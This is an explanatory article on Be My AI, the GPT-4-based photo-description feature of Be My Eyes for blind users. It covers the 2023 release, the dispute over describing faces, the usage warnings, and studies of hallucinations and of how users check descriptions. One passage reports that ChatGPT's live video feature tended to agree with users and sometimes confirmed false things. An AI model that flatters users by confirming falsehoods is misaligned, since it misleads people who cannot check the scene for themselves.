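# Be My AI: Its Public Release in 2023 and the Reliability of Its Descriptions

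## What Be My AI is and how it was released

Be My AI is a feature of the mobile app Be My Eyes that describes photos for people who are blind or have low vision and answers their questions about the photos. It uses OpenAI models that accept both images and text, starting with GPT-4V (GPT-4 with image input) and moving to GPT-4o in May 2024. Be My Eyes opened the feature to iPhone users from 25 September 2023 and to Android users from 4 December. Both releases were open betas, meaning that all users could try the feature while Be My Eyes still called it unfinished. Many users praised it warmly, but some soon reported that it described things that were not in their photos. People who cannot see a photo often have no quick way to tell that such a description is wrong.

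### From video calls to photos

The Danish start-up Be My Eyes launched its app in 2015 to connect blind people with sighted volunteers. The user starts a video call, and a volunteer, usually a stranger, describes what the phone's camera shows. Mike Buckley, the company's chief executive, told a podcast by Hadley, an organisation for people with vision loss, that most calls are very short. Callers ask, for example, whether a sweater is the green one or which hotel bottle is the shampoo. By September 2023 the app had 6.9 million volunteers for roughly half a million blind and low-vision users, so users could usually find a volunteer.

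Some users still avoided calling volunteers. In a July 2023 speech published as *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind*, Buckley (2024) said users had told the company that they did not want to talk to a stranger (one woman mentioned her messy kitchen) or that they feared taking a volunteer away from someone who needed the help more. In Truthdig's *How the Blind Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a blind essayist called the volunteer calls "an appalling idea" and preferred a machine to "some nosy, sighted stranger".

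To use Be My AI, the user opens the Be My Eyes app, selects the Be My AI tab and takes a picture, or shares one from the phone's photo library or a web page. The app sends the picture to OpenAI's model, which writes a description. According to Be My Eyes' help pages, the text arrives all at once because this suits screen readers, the software that reads a phone's display aloud. Deafblind users can read it on a braille display. An "Ask more" button then opens a chat where the user can type follow-up questions, add more photos or call a sighted volunteer. If the photo is too dark or blurred, the reply should include a request for another, and the user can also ask whether the picture is out of focus. Be My AI works only with still photos and needs an internet connection.

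Aaron Cannon, an accessibility specialist, demonstrated such an exchange in a December 2023 episode of the National Federation of the Blind's podcast *AI and the Blind*. Cannon's daughter had photographed the yard, and the description mentioned brown, white and speckled chickens, patches of snow, and what appeared to be a few pieces of broccoli. Cannon asked how many chickens there were and of what breeds. After a long wait, Be My AI answered that there were ten, possibly Rhode Island Reds, perhaps Leghorns, and one that could be a Sussex or a Wyandotte. Cannon does keep Rhode Island Reds, but the rest are Brahmas, which the answer did not mention.

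The descriptions mix right and wrong details because of how the model produces them. It converts the photo into numbers, predicts a likely next word (or piece of a word) from these numbers and the text so far, adds it, and repeats until the description is complete. The predictions also depend on patterns in the model's training data, so when the photo gives little information about a detail, the model can add something plausible but false in the same fluent prose. *An Answer-Shaped Object*, an essay published on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products, is named for the way the output has the form of an answer whether or not it is true.

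A statement that nothing in the image supports is commonly called a "hallucination". An AppleVis user called mr grieves received one in November 2023, while looking for a retractable dog lead. He photographed the room and asked whether the lead was in the picture. The reply placed it on the door handle, at about waist height. He felt around for it without success, then asked for a description of the lead. The reply described a black grip and a grey cord, which was roughly what he expected. When his wife came home, she found no lead in the room. Asking for a description was a sensible check, but the same process produced both answers, and the second made the error more convincing.

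### The release

Be My Eyes announced the feature on 14 March 2023 under the name "Virtual Volunteer". Its *Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer)* (2023) presented conversation as the main advance over older image-recognition tools. A user could photograph the inside of a refrigerator, learn what was in it, and then ask for recipes. If the tool could not answer, it would offer a call to a volunteer. Only a small group of testers had access at that point, but others could join a waiting list. Three days later, The Next Web's *New GPT-4 app can be ‘life-changing’ for visually-impaired people, say users* (2023) reported enthusiasm among users.

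The testers did not think the name fit, and Buckley announced the new one in his speech of 6 July. Be My Eyes published its own post, *Introducing* (2023), on 7 August and promised to start admitting people from the waiting list on 14 August. By the public release, the test group had grown from nearly 200 people to more than 19,000.

The iPhone release began on 25 September and took some weeks. Joe Lonergan, writing for the charity Vision Ireland, reported that Buckley said the company was admitting users in batches of 10,000 to protect its servers.

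Be My AI was released on Android on 4 December 2023. The date is easy to get wrong because the launch post of 25 September, Be My Eyes' *Announcing ‘Be My AI,’ Soon Available for Hundreds of Thousands* (2023), now refers to an open beta for "iOS and Android users". The same post promises that week's release to iPhone users only, and an update note at the top gives 4 December as the Android release date. In mid-October the company was still testing the Android version with a closed group. Be My Eyes' *Be My AI™ Beta Now Officially Available On Android Smartphones* (2023) confirms the December date.

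Be My Eyes said it offered an Android version because Android phones were cheaper. An iPhone could cost more than $1,000. In the global south, where the company said most blind people live, many Android phones sold for under $200, and used ones for $100 or less. The company called these cheaper phones "completely adequate" for both volunteer calls and AI descriptions.

Be My Eyes' *Be My AI Hits One Million Sessions* (2023), dated 18 October, reported a million sessions, with more than 5,500 people now using the feature each day and asking more than 30,000 questions, or between five and six each. The headline says the feature reached a million sessions two weeks after its release, while the text says "a few weeks"; the post came out 23 days after the release on 25 September. In December the company wrote of "several million descriptions" in the first month on iPhone, which is hard to reconcile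 with the October post. At 30,000 a day, a month's questions come to about 900,000, so the company may have counted descriptions differently from questions, or have had a later and busier month in mind. All these figures are the company's own, and they measure use regardless of whether the descriptions were correct.

### Reception

On the day of the iPhone release, Lane (2023) started a thread on the AppleVis forum, *Exciting news! Be My Eyes is going live with Be My AI*, and called the feature "potentially life changing". Lane had been in the test group since its early days, and the post was partly publicity, since it also asked for testimonials that Be My Eyes could promote. The replies were more mixed. One user found the descriptions of a dog photo and of Instagram pictures "just wow incredible". Danny Norris, who lives alone, used Be My AI to install a new internet router without sighted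 help. It identified the ports, found a power button that Norris had missed by touch, and gave the colour of the indicator light. Norris switched to Seeing AI, a Microsoft app, for the printed label because Be My AI did not read text well enough. Even after the search for the lead, mr grieves wrote that they "absolutely love this app", but added that nobody should take everything in its descriptions as fact.

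Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, published the essay "I'm Totally Blind. Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Me Rediscover the World" in Slate on 11 October 2023. Costabel's later writing is more ambivalent. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* summarises a BBC article in which Costabel considers the risks of letting an AI model judge one's appearance.

In *Through the AIs of the Blind* (2023), another AppleVis thread from that autumn, David Goldfield, blind from birth, said he had had no interest in photos until Be My AI described a relative's travel pictures. Tyler, a member of the site's editorial team who is also blind from birth, found that much visual detail overwhelming and mostly wanted the gist of an uncaptioned picture in a group chat. John H liked the detail but chose carefully which images to share because he didn't know where the apps sent them.

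Complaints about how Be My AI described things came up on the National Federation of the Blind's podcast. Gary Wunder, editor of the organisation's magazine, used it to tell hotel shampoo from conditioner in the shower, where a video call would have been awkward. But he wanted to ask his question first instead of hearing about the shower stall and the towel rack. Melissa Riccobono, one of the hosts, objected to "judgy" remarks that a room looked cozy or bare. Cannon rather liked such remarks, because users can ask what they are based on, but wondered whether the feature would ever call an outfit hideous.

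McDonnall's *Remote Sighted Assistance App Use and Thoughts About “Sighted” Assistance* gives some idea of how common each view was. It reports answers that blind and low-vision people gave in 2023 for a study of technology at work. Of the Be My Eyes users among them, 46.9% had tried Be My AI, and 76 people offered an opinion. All but one said something positive, and more than half were enthusiastic. Eleven also mentioned something negative, and three did not trust its accuracy. These 76 had chosen to try a new feature, so the result probably leans towards praise. Their opinions are also a poor measure of accuracy, because they do not reflect errors that nobody noticed. When McDonnall asked users of remote sighted assistance apps whether they preferred help from a human or from AI, 69.2% said it depended on the task, 28.2% chose a human and 2.6% chose AI.

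### Descriptions of faces

The sharpest dispute of 2023 was over the feature's refusal to describe faces. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a reprint of a July New York Times report, says that Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, lost access to these descriptions. The app instead gave him a notice that it had obscured faces for privacy. OpenAI was concerned that its model could recognise some public figures, and that places such as Illinois and Europe require consent to use biometric data, which include facial measurements. It also feared that the model would make improper judgements about people's gender or emotional state.

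David Redmond, also writing for Vision Ireland, and his colleagues found that in September the app went from blurring faces to refusing any photo that contained one. Testers could no longer use it for family pictures or much of social media, and arguments in Facebook groups grew heated.

Be My Eyes sided with the testers in its 18 September statement, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). The company distinguished identifying a person, which it agreed raised hard legal questions, from describing what a person looks like. The testers argued that without descriptions, blind people could not easily check their own appearance, enjoy family photos or follow what others were discussing in films and online. Mosen argued that he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. Be My Eyes warned that a full solution might not come soon, but according to Redmond, the face descriptions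 returned the next morning.

Since then, Be My AI has been allowed to describe people in a photo but not to name them. Illinois has tighter restrictions. Lonergan reports that Hans Jørgen Wiberg, the founder of Be My Eyes, said the solution to the dispute was to block the feature in that state. According to the company's help pages, the block is narrower, and users in Illinois can get descriptions of photos but not of the faces in them. The pages cite the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which has cost other companies hundreds of millions of dollars in litigation. Be My Eyes believes that its descriptions comply with the law because they don't identify anyone, and says the block is a precaution to protect the service everywhere else.

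Redmond welcomed the return of face descriptions but did not think description and identification were so easy to separate. Be My AI had once given him a person's name without his asking, and had described someone's hair as messy. People in the background of a photo have not agreed to either. He compared the issue to taking a guide dog in a taxi, where society decided long ago that the passenger's right outweighs the driver's objection. He thought society had not yet settled the question for faces. Bendel (2024), in *How Can Generative AI Enhance the Well-being of Blind?*, is concerned instead about the users. He argues that blind users gain independence from the tool but come to depend on the world view and morality of the company that provides it. The September episode supports him to some extent, since users lost face descriptions and got them back within days, with no control over either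 change.

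## What testing before release found and what users were warned against

### The pilot

On the day of the iPhone release, OpenAI published the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them. It includes a short account of the Be My AI pilot. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the feature from March to early August 2023. By September the group had grown to 16,000, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, or between one and two each. The launch post by Be My Eyes puts the group at more than 19,000, which may be a later count.

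Testers reported hallucinations and other errors. They were particularly concerned that the model could get basic things wrong in a confident tone. One tester wrote that it "very confidently told me there was an item on a menu" when it wasn't there.

Jonathan Mosen, the New Zealand tester who later lost access to face descriptions, had a similar experience while the feature was still called Virtual Volunteer. In *Visual description via AI, the promise and the problem*, he recalls asking about the buttons on his Samsung television remote. The tool recognised the brand but described a different Samsung remote, with the buttons in another order, so he got the wrong results when he pressed them. It sounded less certain about a holiday photo from the Tower of London, writing that a black bird appeared to be "a crow or a raven".

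OpenAI wrote that errors became noticeably less frequent and less severe during the pilot, and that testers noticed Be My AI reading printed text better and giving more detailed descriptions. It gave no error rate for the start or end of the pilot, so the claim doesn't show how much the tool improved or how often it still made mistakes. At 25,000 descriptions a day, even a 1% error rate would mean 250 wrong descriptions daily.

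In August, Be My Eyes reported that it had received feedback on more than 10,000 sessions, which gave it some data for counting errors. But testers who could not see their photos could only report the errors they noticed. A fall in complaints might therefore mean that the model made fewer errors, or that its errors had become harder to notice. The group of testers also grew from 200 people to 16,000, and the newcomers may have photographed different things.

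In OpenAI's internal tests, the model refused to identify people in photos more than 98% of the time. After further training, it also refused every request in a test of "ungrounded inferences", which are conclusions that the image and text do not justify, such as a guess at a woman's job from her picture. These tests measured whether the model declined to answer, not how often it described a kitchen or a menu correctly.

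OpenAI also asked outside experts to look for failures, and some of what they found matters for reading labels. The model sometimes merged two pieces of text that were close together in a scientific figure into a term that did not exist, and it could miss words or characters. Medically trained testers found that it could answer the same question about a medical image correctly one time and incorrectly another. OpenAI concluded that this version was not fit for "any medical function". The experts' examples were scientific figures and medical scans, not pill boxes photographed by blind people at home. They are good reason for caution about medicines, but they don't show how often the model would misread a label.

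### The warnings

Mike Buckley, the chief executive of Be My Eyes, told Mosen that the first testers had to agree not to use the tool in place of a white cane or guide dog. He thought it might help with navigation once it could handle video, but said "we're just not there yet".

Be My Eyes published new terms of service on 4 September 2023, two weeks before they took effect for existing users. In a summary of the terms, Be My Eyes (2023) told people not to use the app to cross the street or to replace a white cane, guide dog or other mobility aid. The summary did not mention medicines or that the AI could be wrong.

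Under Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2023), users agreed not to rely on the AI for critical purposes or for medical issues "like reading a prescription dosage", or to make it the sole basis for an action that could cause harm. The terms did not mention allergens. The company explained that the AI might describe something that was not in the photo, and told users that they "should evaluate the accuracy" of its results.

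Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote in its system card that Be My Eyes had warned testers and future users not to rely on the feature for reading prescriptions, checking ingredient lists for allergens or crossing the street. In its launch post the same day, Be My Eyes warned readers that Be My AI should not replace a mobility aid and that they might still get hallucinations and occasional wrong answers, but it did not mention medicines or allergens. The company repeated these warnings for Android users in December, again omitting both. It may have given the other warnings inside the app or by email, so the posts do not show which warnings any particular user saw.

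Be My Eyes is much plainer in its Help Center, where it answers "No" to the question of whether it is safe to rely on Be My AI for scanning medicine bottles. The company adds that users should not use the feature to read dosages or for other safety issues. The page is undated, and this wording comes from a copy made in August 2026. The page describes the feature as available to all Android users, so this version is very unlikely to be older than December 2023, though the answer about medicines could be older.

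Be My Eyes again revised its *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on 12 February for new users and on 1 March for existing ones. The company announced "new express restrictions" on the use of AI. In the section on Be My AI, it added a ban on relying on the tool in emergencies or to check food for allergens. It also put a warning against identifying medicines with Be My AI in the safety list near the top of the document, where people are more likely to read it. The earlier terms already banned relying on the AI for critical purposes and for prescription dosages, and advised users to evaluate its accuracy. One passage now tells users that they "must" do so, although the older "should" also remains.

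In the new terms, the company "strongly" urges people who use the feature for forbidden tasks to have a human review the AI's results before they decide what to do, which suggests that it expects some people to break the rules. Users also waive all legal claims against Be My Eyes for harm caused by the AI's output. The section on Be My AI in the 2023 terms had no such waiver, though elsewhere in that document the company disclaimed responsibility for the accuracy of AI results. The revised terms explain the risks more clearly and make it more explicit that users bear the consequences of errors.

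These bans work only if users obey them. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse certain requests about people in photos, but the refusals in its system card do not include reading a medicine label or an ingredient list.

### Uses the companies promoted

Be My Eyes promoted several uses that were close to the ones it warned against. Its launch post suggested reading the number of a bus, checking the departures screen at a station or airport, and getting the cooking directions from a box of popcorn. Someone using the AI to read a bus number is relying on it to travel and is waiting near traffic, although they don't have to cross a street and can usually recover from boarding the wrong bus. The popcorn example is closer, because food packages usually list ingredients too, and a user who has just heard the cooking directions could naturally ask whether the popcorn contains milk. By OpenAI's account,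 Be My Eyes warned against that kind of question. The post also suggested reading restaurant menus, even though the pilot's best-known error was an invented menu item.

The company can fairly distinguish between information about a journey and the skill of walking safely, since knowing which bus has arrived does not replace a cane. But the early publicity blurred this distinction. In its March 2023 announcement, Be My Eyes promised resources to help blind people "better navigate physical environments". Thred's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT 4 is helping the visually impaired* features a TikTok video, marked as an advertisement, in which the blind content creator Lucy Edwards asks whether AI can tell her where to go on the London Underground.

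OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, a customer story from the same period, describes a user who navigated a railway system with point-by-point instructions for reaching a destination safely. In it, Jesper Hvirring Henriksen, chief technology officer of Be My Eyes, contrasted the new tool with basic image recognition, which he said could not work out that a ball on the ground was a tripping hazard. Finding such obstacles is one of the main purposes of a white cane.

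OpenAI promoted a more ambitious outdoor use in May 2024, when it announced GPT-4o. For the launch it filmed Andy Lane, the blind tester who had announced the iPhone release on AppleVis. Lane described the filming there in replies to a post by Gokul (2024), *OpenAI live stream discussion*. At a lake in Hyde Park in London, the model told him what the ducks were doing as they swam. To hail a taxi, he asked it to stay silent until it saw one. After a while he worried that it had forgotten and asked whether it was still looking. It said it was, and that a car had passed but no taxi yet. It told him when a taxi came, and commented on his guide dog leading him into it.

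The caption on a still from the video in CNN's *‘We Don’t Want to Leave People Behind’* (2024) refers to an AI-powered version of Be My Eyes, but Lane says he used the ChatGPT app on an OpenAI representative's phone. Be My Eyes users could not do the same afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (13 May 2024), the company released only text and image input to the public, with video to follow. The August 2026 copy of the Be My Eyes Help Center still states that users cannot send videos to Be My AI.

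Lane had his dog with him, so the demonstration did not break the rule against replacing a guide dog. But he relied on the model to know when a vehicle was approaching. While it was silent, he could not tell whether no taxi had come or the model had missed one, and he checked by asking the model. Lane called GPT-4o "an incredible leap forward" but warned other users that it still hallucinated occasionally.

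OpenAI released live video to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 12 December 2024. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) tested it with eight blind or low-vision people in unfamiliar indoor and outdoor places. Two researchers accompanied each participant and stepped in when needed for safety. The feature worked well when the scene was still and the answer was in view. For example, when one participant held up three chocolate bars, it correctly identified the one with the most cocoa.

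The feature did worse when users were moving. It did not keep describing what was happening around them, so they had to repeat their questions, and it made mistakes about distances and directions. It also tended to agree with users, which sometimes led it to confirm things that were false. Eight people are too few to show how often someone could hail a taxi this way, but Chang and colleagues found that the feature struggled most with moving scenes, the kind OpenAI had chosen for its video.

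### The volunteer as a check

Be My Eyes already ran a service with millions of sighted volunteers, so it could respond to doubts about accuracy in a way that most AI companies cannot. In its posts of August, September and December 2023, it told users that they could call a volunteer to check the AI's results. OpenAI also described the volunteers as a means of "human verification" and as a fallback for images that the AI could not identify or process.

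*(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) describes a case in which this worked well, although the AI was ChatGPT's voice mode, not Be My AI. A blind woman whom the study calls Laura was looking for a stain on a blanket. ChatGPT failed to help her find it, so she called a Be My Eyes volunteer, and they found it together. Laura knew what she was looking for and that she had not found it, so she had a clear reason to call.

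Many errors give the user no reason to doubt the description. Mosen discovered the mistake about his remote because the buttons did the wrong things, but he pointed out that blind users may be unable to judge some descriptions without help from a sighted person they trust. If someone asked for the ingredients of a packaged meal and the model skipped a line that mentions nuts, the list would still sound complete. Be My Eyes recommends human review in its terms, "particularly if there is any doubt", but a plausible list is unlikely to raise doubt.

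Users could solve this problem by checking every description with a volunteer, but the AI would then save no time and be of little use to the people who had welcomed it because they disliked calling strangers.

The terms of service also limit what a volunteer can check. In both the 2023 and 2026 versions, Be My Eyes states that none of its services are intended for medical use, and users agree not to share health information with volunteers. The 2026 version also bans using any part of the service for critical purposes that could affect health or safety. Read literally, the terms prevent users from asking a volunteer to check a medicine label, even though the company urges people to consult a human about one. The company also rules out using either volunteers or AI for crossing streets.

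Mosen proposed that the tool give a confidence rating with each description and be trained not to guess. A low rating would give users a reason to call someone even when a description sounded plausible. This would only work if the ratings were low when the descriptions were wrong, because a high rating on a false description would make users even less likely to suspect the error.

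## What blind users report about errors and how they check them

Several research teams interviewed Be My AI users in the months after the iPhone release. The pilot testers had mostly complained of errors, but these users also explained how they found errors and what they did when they were unsure.

### The errors people noticed

*Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 14 users in the United States, ten of them blind and four with low vision. The first paper on these interviews, *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, July 2024), adds that all 14 had used Be My AI for at least two months. The interviews ended before March 2024, so they concern the GPT-4V version.

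Xie and colleagues also collected 50 of Be My AI's descriptions. Four participants supplied 22, and the other 28 came from public posts between 25 September 2023 and 31 March 2024. Only 27 came with the photo. The researchers used the descriptions as examples and did not count the errors. A count would have meant little, since people probably post the descriptions that impressed or amused them.

Four of the 14 participants had come across invented objects. One, a schoolteacher who has been blind since birth, was told in a description that there was an object behind her. She searched and found nothing, but this was not conclusive because an object might have been out of reach or have moved since she took the photo. She then asked someone, who told her that there was nothing behind her in the picture. Another participant knew her home well enough to tell that objects Be My AI described next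 to her dogs did not exist.

Three participants reported problems with gender. In one case, Be My AI took a woman's hidden ponytail for short hair and got her gender wrong. In another, it wrote only "a person" for a woman with short hair, which is vague but not false. The two complaints about age were also mild. One mother said it had overestimated her daughter's age by a year, a mistake a sighted stranger could easily make. The other participant objected to the words "an old woman" for someone with grey hair, and would have preferred to hear about the hair and draw her own conclusion.

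Be My AI usually ended its descriptions with a remark about mood or atmosphere. It told one participant that a cat curled up on a blanket looked "peaceful and happy and rested", but she wanted "only the facts of it". Such remarks are hard to check, because even a sighted helper who can confirm that the cat is curled up can only guess whether it is happy. The woman with the dogs liked having them, as long as she could change them.

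Eight participants had trouble aiming the camera. Be My AI could tell them that a photo was blurred or cut off, but not which way to move the phone. One participant was asked to put a label in the frame and did not know how. Volunteers on a video call could guide people as they moved, and one volunteer told a participant that her lights were off. Better guidance would probably also reduce other errors.

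Some descriptions were accurate but left out something the user needed to know. In one public post, a user photographed eggs in a frying pan. Be My AI described the three eggs, the broken yolk and the surroundings, but did not mention any shell. When she asked whether there was shell in the eggs, it replied that there was a small piece near the bottom left of the broken yolk. Nothing in the first description suggested a problem, and she found the shell because she already knew to ask about it.

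### Four ways of checking

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, focused on how people check AI results. They interviewed 26 people in September and October 2023, while Be My AI was rolling out to iPhone users. Before the interviews, they asked participants for examples of results they trusted, doubted or felt unsure about. All 26 used Microsoft's Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI.

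Many of the errors in the study come from older apps. Seeing AI read the date 10/01 on a work document as October 1st instead of 10 January, and it mixed the lines of a brownie recipe with the nutrition facts on the same box. These errors do not show how GPT-4V handles dates or packaging. The ways users check for errors are more likely to apply to GPT-4V too, because users of either kind of app hear a result and cannot compare it with the picture.

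Participants learned what to expect from an app by trying it where they already knew the answer or where a mistake would do no harm. With text, this worked so well that some corrected errors without thinking. One knew that "dot corn" in a web address meant "dot com". Errors in a fluent description of a room are seldom this obvious. What people learn this way can also go out of date. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, 2025), based on interviews with 20 blind screen-reader users, lists constantly changing capabilities among the difficulties of generative AI. Be My AI changed models within eight months of its iPhone release.

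Some participants used touch or hearing to identify objects. One could tell canned beans from corn or tomatoes by shaking the can. When an app described a package as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", another felt the cellophane and recognised corn on the cob. A third was fairly sure from the fabric that a shirt was the lavender one, although Seeing AI had described it as light blue. These checks are quick and do not depend on the AI, but they only work if the object is within reach and the user has some memory of how it feels or sounds, so they cannot be used for things like a relative's holiday photo.

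For important matters, participants planned to ask a sighted friend or relative they trusted. For minor ones, they asked whatever sighted person was around. One would check the colour of a shirt with the driver who came to pick them up. Another asked a sighted person only if something seemed wrong and the matter was important. Sighted people also make mistakes. In Xie and colleagues' first paper, a man was told the wrong colour for a tie by a volunteer who hadn't mentioned being colour-blind.

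Participants ran the same picture or document through a second app or a scanner. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that blind people also retake photos from other angles or against other backgrounds and listen for inconsistencies. When descriptions disagree, the user knows there is an error but not what it is. After one app reported a clock in a room and another reported a hat, the participant wondered whether the object was either. Another participant could tell that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but Seeing AI couldn't help because the buttons had symbols instead of text.

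A participant who worked in a school wanted to give their family the extension number of their work phone for emergencies, and asked Be My AI to read it. They then called the number to see whether their own phone would ring, and reached the school counsellor instead. The call tested the number directly, which made it a better check than a second app, which might have misread the same photo in the same way.

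Users can also question Be My AI itself, but its answers are weaker evidence. One participant in the study by Alharbi and colleagues sent it a photo from a nature trail, and it called their white cane a hiking pole. When asked whether the object was a hiking pole or a white cane, it again said hiking pole. Xie and colleagues suggest, but did not test, asking for a description of the whole photo and then of each square in a three-by-three grid, to see whether the answers are consistent. A second answer from the same model can agree with the first and still be false, as mr grieves found with his dog lead.

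### A bar and a staff room

People usually judge whether a description is plausible before checking it. Two of the Be My AI cases that Alharbi and colleagues collected show how much that judgment depends on what the user already knows.

One participant used Be My AI in a bar they visited often. It named brands that the participant "knew for a fact" the bar did not sell, so they dismissed the result. They guessed that the model had recognised one tequila, assumed another must be next to it, and made up its name.

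In the second, the participant with the wrong phone extension used Be My AI to get a sense of their staff room. The description included a vending machine, which seemed odd because they had worked in several schools and had never come across one in a staff lounge. They waited until some teachers had finished talking, then asked and learned that the description was correct.

Both users noticed that the description conflicted with their expectations, but the first user had better grounds for doubt. That user knew what the particular bar sold, while the second knew only what staff rooms are usually like, which is poor evidence about any one room. If the second user had dismissed the vending machine as readily as the first dismissed the tequila, they would have missed a true and useful detail. Judging descriptions by plausibility leads people to doubt unexpected details, which are often the most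 useful ones to someone who cannot see the room.

The same test doesn't catch false details that are plausible for the setting. If Be My AI had invented a bottle of a brand that the bar did sell, or a kettle in the staff room, neither user would have had any reason to ask about it.

Blind users can have good reason to doubt a description and still doubt the wrong detail. For *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind people who regularly used Be My AI, between January and March 2024. They gave the participants a stock photo of a man walking a dog. Be My AI described a guide dog that appeared to be a black Rottweiler, with a white cane in the man's left hand and the leash in his right. Three participants doubted the breed, and one explained that Rottweilers are not generally used as guide dogs.

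Adnin and Das found different errors. Nothing in the photo showed that the dog was a guide dog, and the description had swapped the man's hands. The participants were right that a Rottweiler was an unlikely guide dog, but they suspected the breed, when the unsupported claim was that it was a guide dog. One participant, called Ethan in the study, learned more by questioning Be My AI. It confidently repeated the breed, but when he told it to prove that the dog was a guide dog, it replied that it had assumed so because of the cane. In this case, a follow-up question helped because Ethan asked for the evidence behind a particular claim. Adnin and Das do not report that anyone noticed the swapped hands unprompted.

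### When people decide to check

Checking takes time, so people do not check everything. Adnin and Das conclude that four factors shape whether users check an answer. Context is what the information is for, such as work, health or private amusement. Stakes are how serious an error would be in the particular case. On the same food package, a mistake about allergens matters more than one about heating time. Verifiability is how easily the user can check the answer, and believability is how convincing it sounds.

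A user may check even a convincing description when the stakes are high, but accept a slightly doubtful one when no sighted person is available. One participant asked someone sighted to check Be My AI's descriptions before she published them with her images, because she did not want to mislead other blind readers.

Believability is the least reliable guide of the four factors, since a false description can also be rich and convincing. Some participants who were sceptical of generative AI in general still tended to trust Be My AI's descriptions. They found them detailed enough and valued not having to ask a sighted person, which checking would often have required. The four factors are the researchers' interpretation of 19 interviews, and the study did not measure how much each one affects behaviour.

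Mosen's proposed confidence rating is meant to help users judge whether to believe a description. Participants in the study by Alharbi and colleagues disagreed about such ratings. One thought they would take a rating such as 80% for a scanned document as a reason to find a person to read it. Another objected that the app cannot calculate its accuracy because it has no original to compare its result with. A third did not want the extra information, because an app was "either working or it's not working".

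Studies agree more about the effect of stakes. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) reports interviews with 19 blind and low-vision people who used Be My AI or Seeing AI along with general chatbots. Participants preferred to rely on a person for financial, medical and navigation-critical information, and found checking easiest when they already knew something about the subject. *Når generativ AI fejler* (Paasch, 2025), a Danish master's thesis on six blind Be My AI users, likewise found that their trust varied with the context and the possible consequences.

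McDonnall's 2023 survey suggests that choosing between human and AI help by task is common beyond these small groups. About 64% of its 325 respondents used a remote sighted assistance app at least monthly, and most app users said their choice depended on the task. Six of those who gave an opinion of Be My AI said they could not or would not use it for work, or preferred human help at work. One would not rely on it for "crucial tasks that require a high degree of reliability".

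As Dey and colleagues point out, people can limit AI to low-stakes tasks only if they can tell in advance which tasks those are. Shopping for food is an example. One woman in Xie and colleagues' first paper learned from Be My AI that a package had an allergy information emblem with labels saying it was free of gluten, dairy and sesame, which helped her choose safe food. The researchers present this as a benefit, and nothing suggests that the description was wrong, but according to OpenAI, Be My Eyes had warned against using the app this way.

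### Errors that went unnoticed

In the same paper, Xie and colleagues call Be My AI "exceptionally precise" about make-up and the colours and patterns of clothes, because participants reported no discrepancies. Most of the participants were totally blind and could not have seen one. A woman in the study by Adnin and Das found that Be My AI had described the clouds and raindrops on her raincoat as hearts and stars. A user who never discovered such an error could have told an interviewer that the feature described clothes well.

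Users may also excuse the errors they notice. All 19 participants in that study first blamed wrong descriptions on the photo, for example on poor lighting or a bad camera angle. One wondered whether a fault in uploading the stock photo had caused the swapped hands, but it had not. Retaking a photo is often sensible, but people who blame their own photography are less likely to count the mistake against the AI.

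The choice of participants adds to the uncertainty. Researchers recruited most of them through organisations of blind people or personal contacts, and Alharbi and colleagues had only one participant over 65. Regular users have had more chances to encounter errors, but the studies include few people who stopped using the feature because of errors.

For these reasons, the interviews show what kinds of error occur and how people deal with them, but not how often either happens. Four of Xie and colleagues' 14 participants had encountered invented objects, but that 29% is a share of participants, not of descriptions. One of the four used Be My AI three or four times a day, or about 200 times over two months, the shortest time anyone in the study had used it. He may have encountered one invented object in that time, or dozens and noticed only a few.

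## Error rates and trust in recorded use

A sighted person has to compare each photo with the AI's description to count the errors that users miss. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, using two-week diaries that 20 blind and low-vision people kept between October and December 2024. The diaries contain 551 entries, typically with a photo, its description and any conversation that followed. For 446 of the entries, the participant also completed a short survey about trust and satisfaction.

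### How close the test app was to Be My AI

The participants used VisionPal, a research app that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built to resemble Be My AI and Seeing AI. They did not use Be My AI itself because researchers have no way to collect usage records from it.

VisionPal differs most from Be My AI in its first description. The researchers told the model to write only one sentence and to leave out anything obvious to a blind person, because they wanted to see what people would ask next. Be My AI's descriptions are much longer, so they contain more statements that could be false.

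VisionPal ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* names GPT-4o as the model behind Be My AI in 2025. The two apps therefore probably used closely related models, though Be My Eyes may give its model different instructions. The diary study came out in 2026, but its error rates are for the 2024 model and do not show how often newer models make mistakes.

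### Errors in descriptions and answers

The researchers counted the hallucinations in each first description and found none in 505 (91.8%), one in 41, and two or more in four. In one of the worst cases, GPT-4o described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light.

Even at VisionPal's low rate, about 16 of the roughly 200 first descriptions that a regular user in Xie and colleagues' study received would have contained something false. His descriptions were longer and came from the older GPT-4V, so the real number could easily have been higher.

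Answers to follow-up questions were much less accurate. Participants asked 626 such questions, and the researchers judged that the photo contained the answer to 549. The answers to 122 of these (22.2%) were wholly or partly false. Answers about text, such as labels, signs and letters, had the most errors.

| Result | All answerable questions | Questions about text and graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or incomplete but not false | 346 (63%) | 64 (41%) |
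| Wholly or partly false | 122 (22%) | 54 (35%) |
| Abstention | 59 (11%) | 28 (18%) |
| Question ignored, or technical failure | 22 (4%) | 10 (6%) |
| Total | 549 | 156 |

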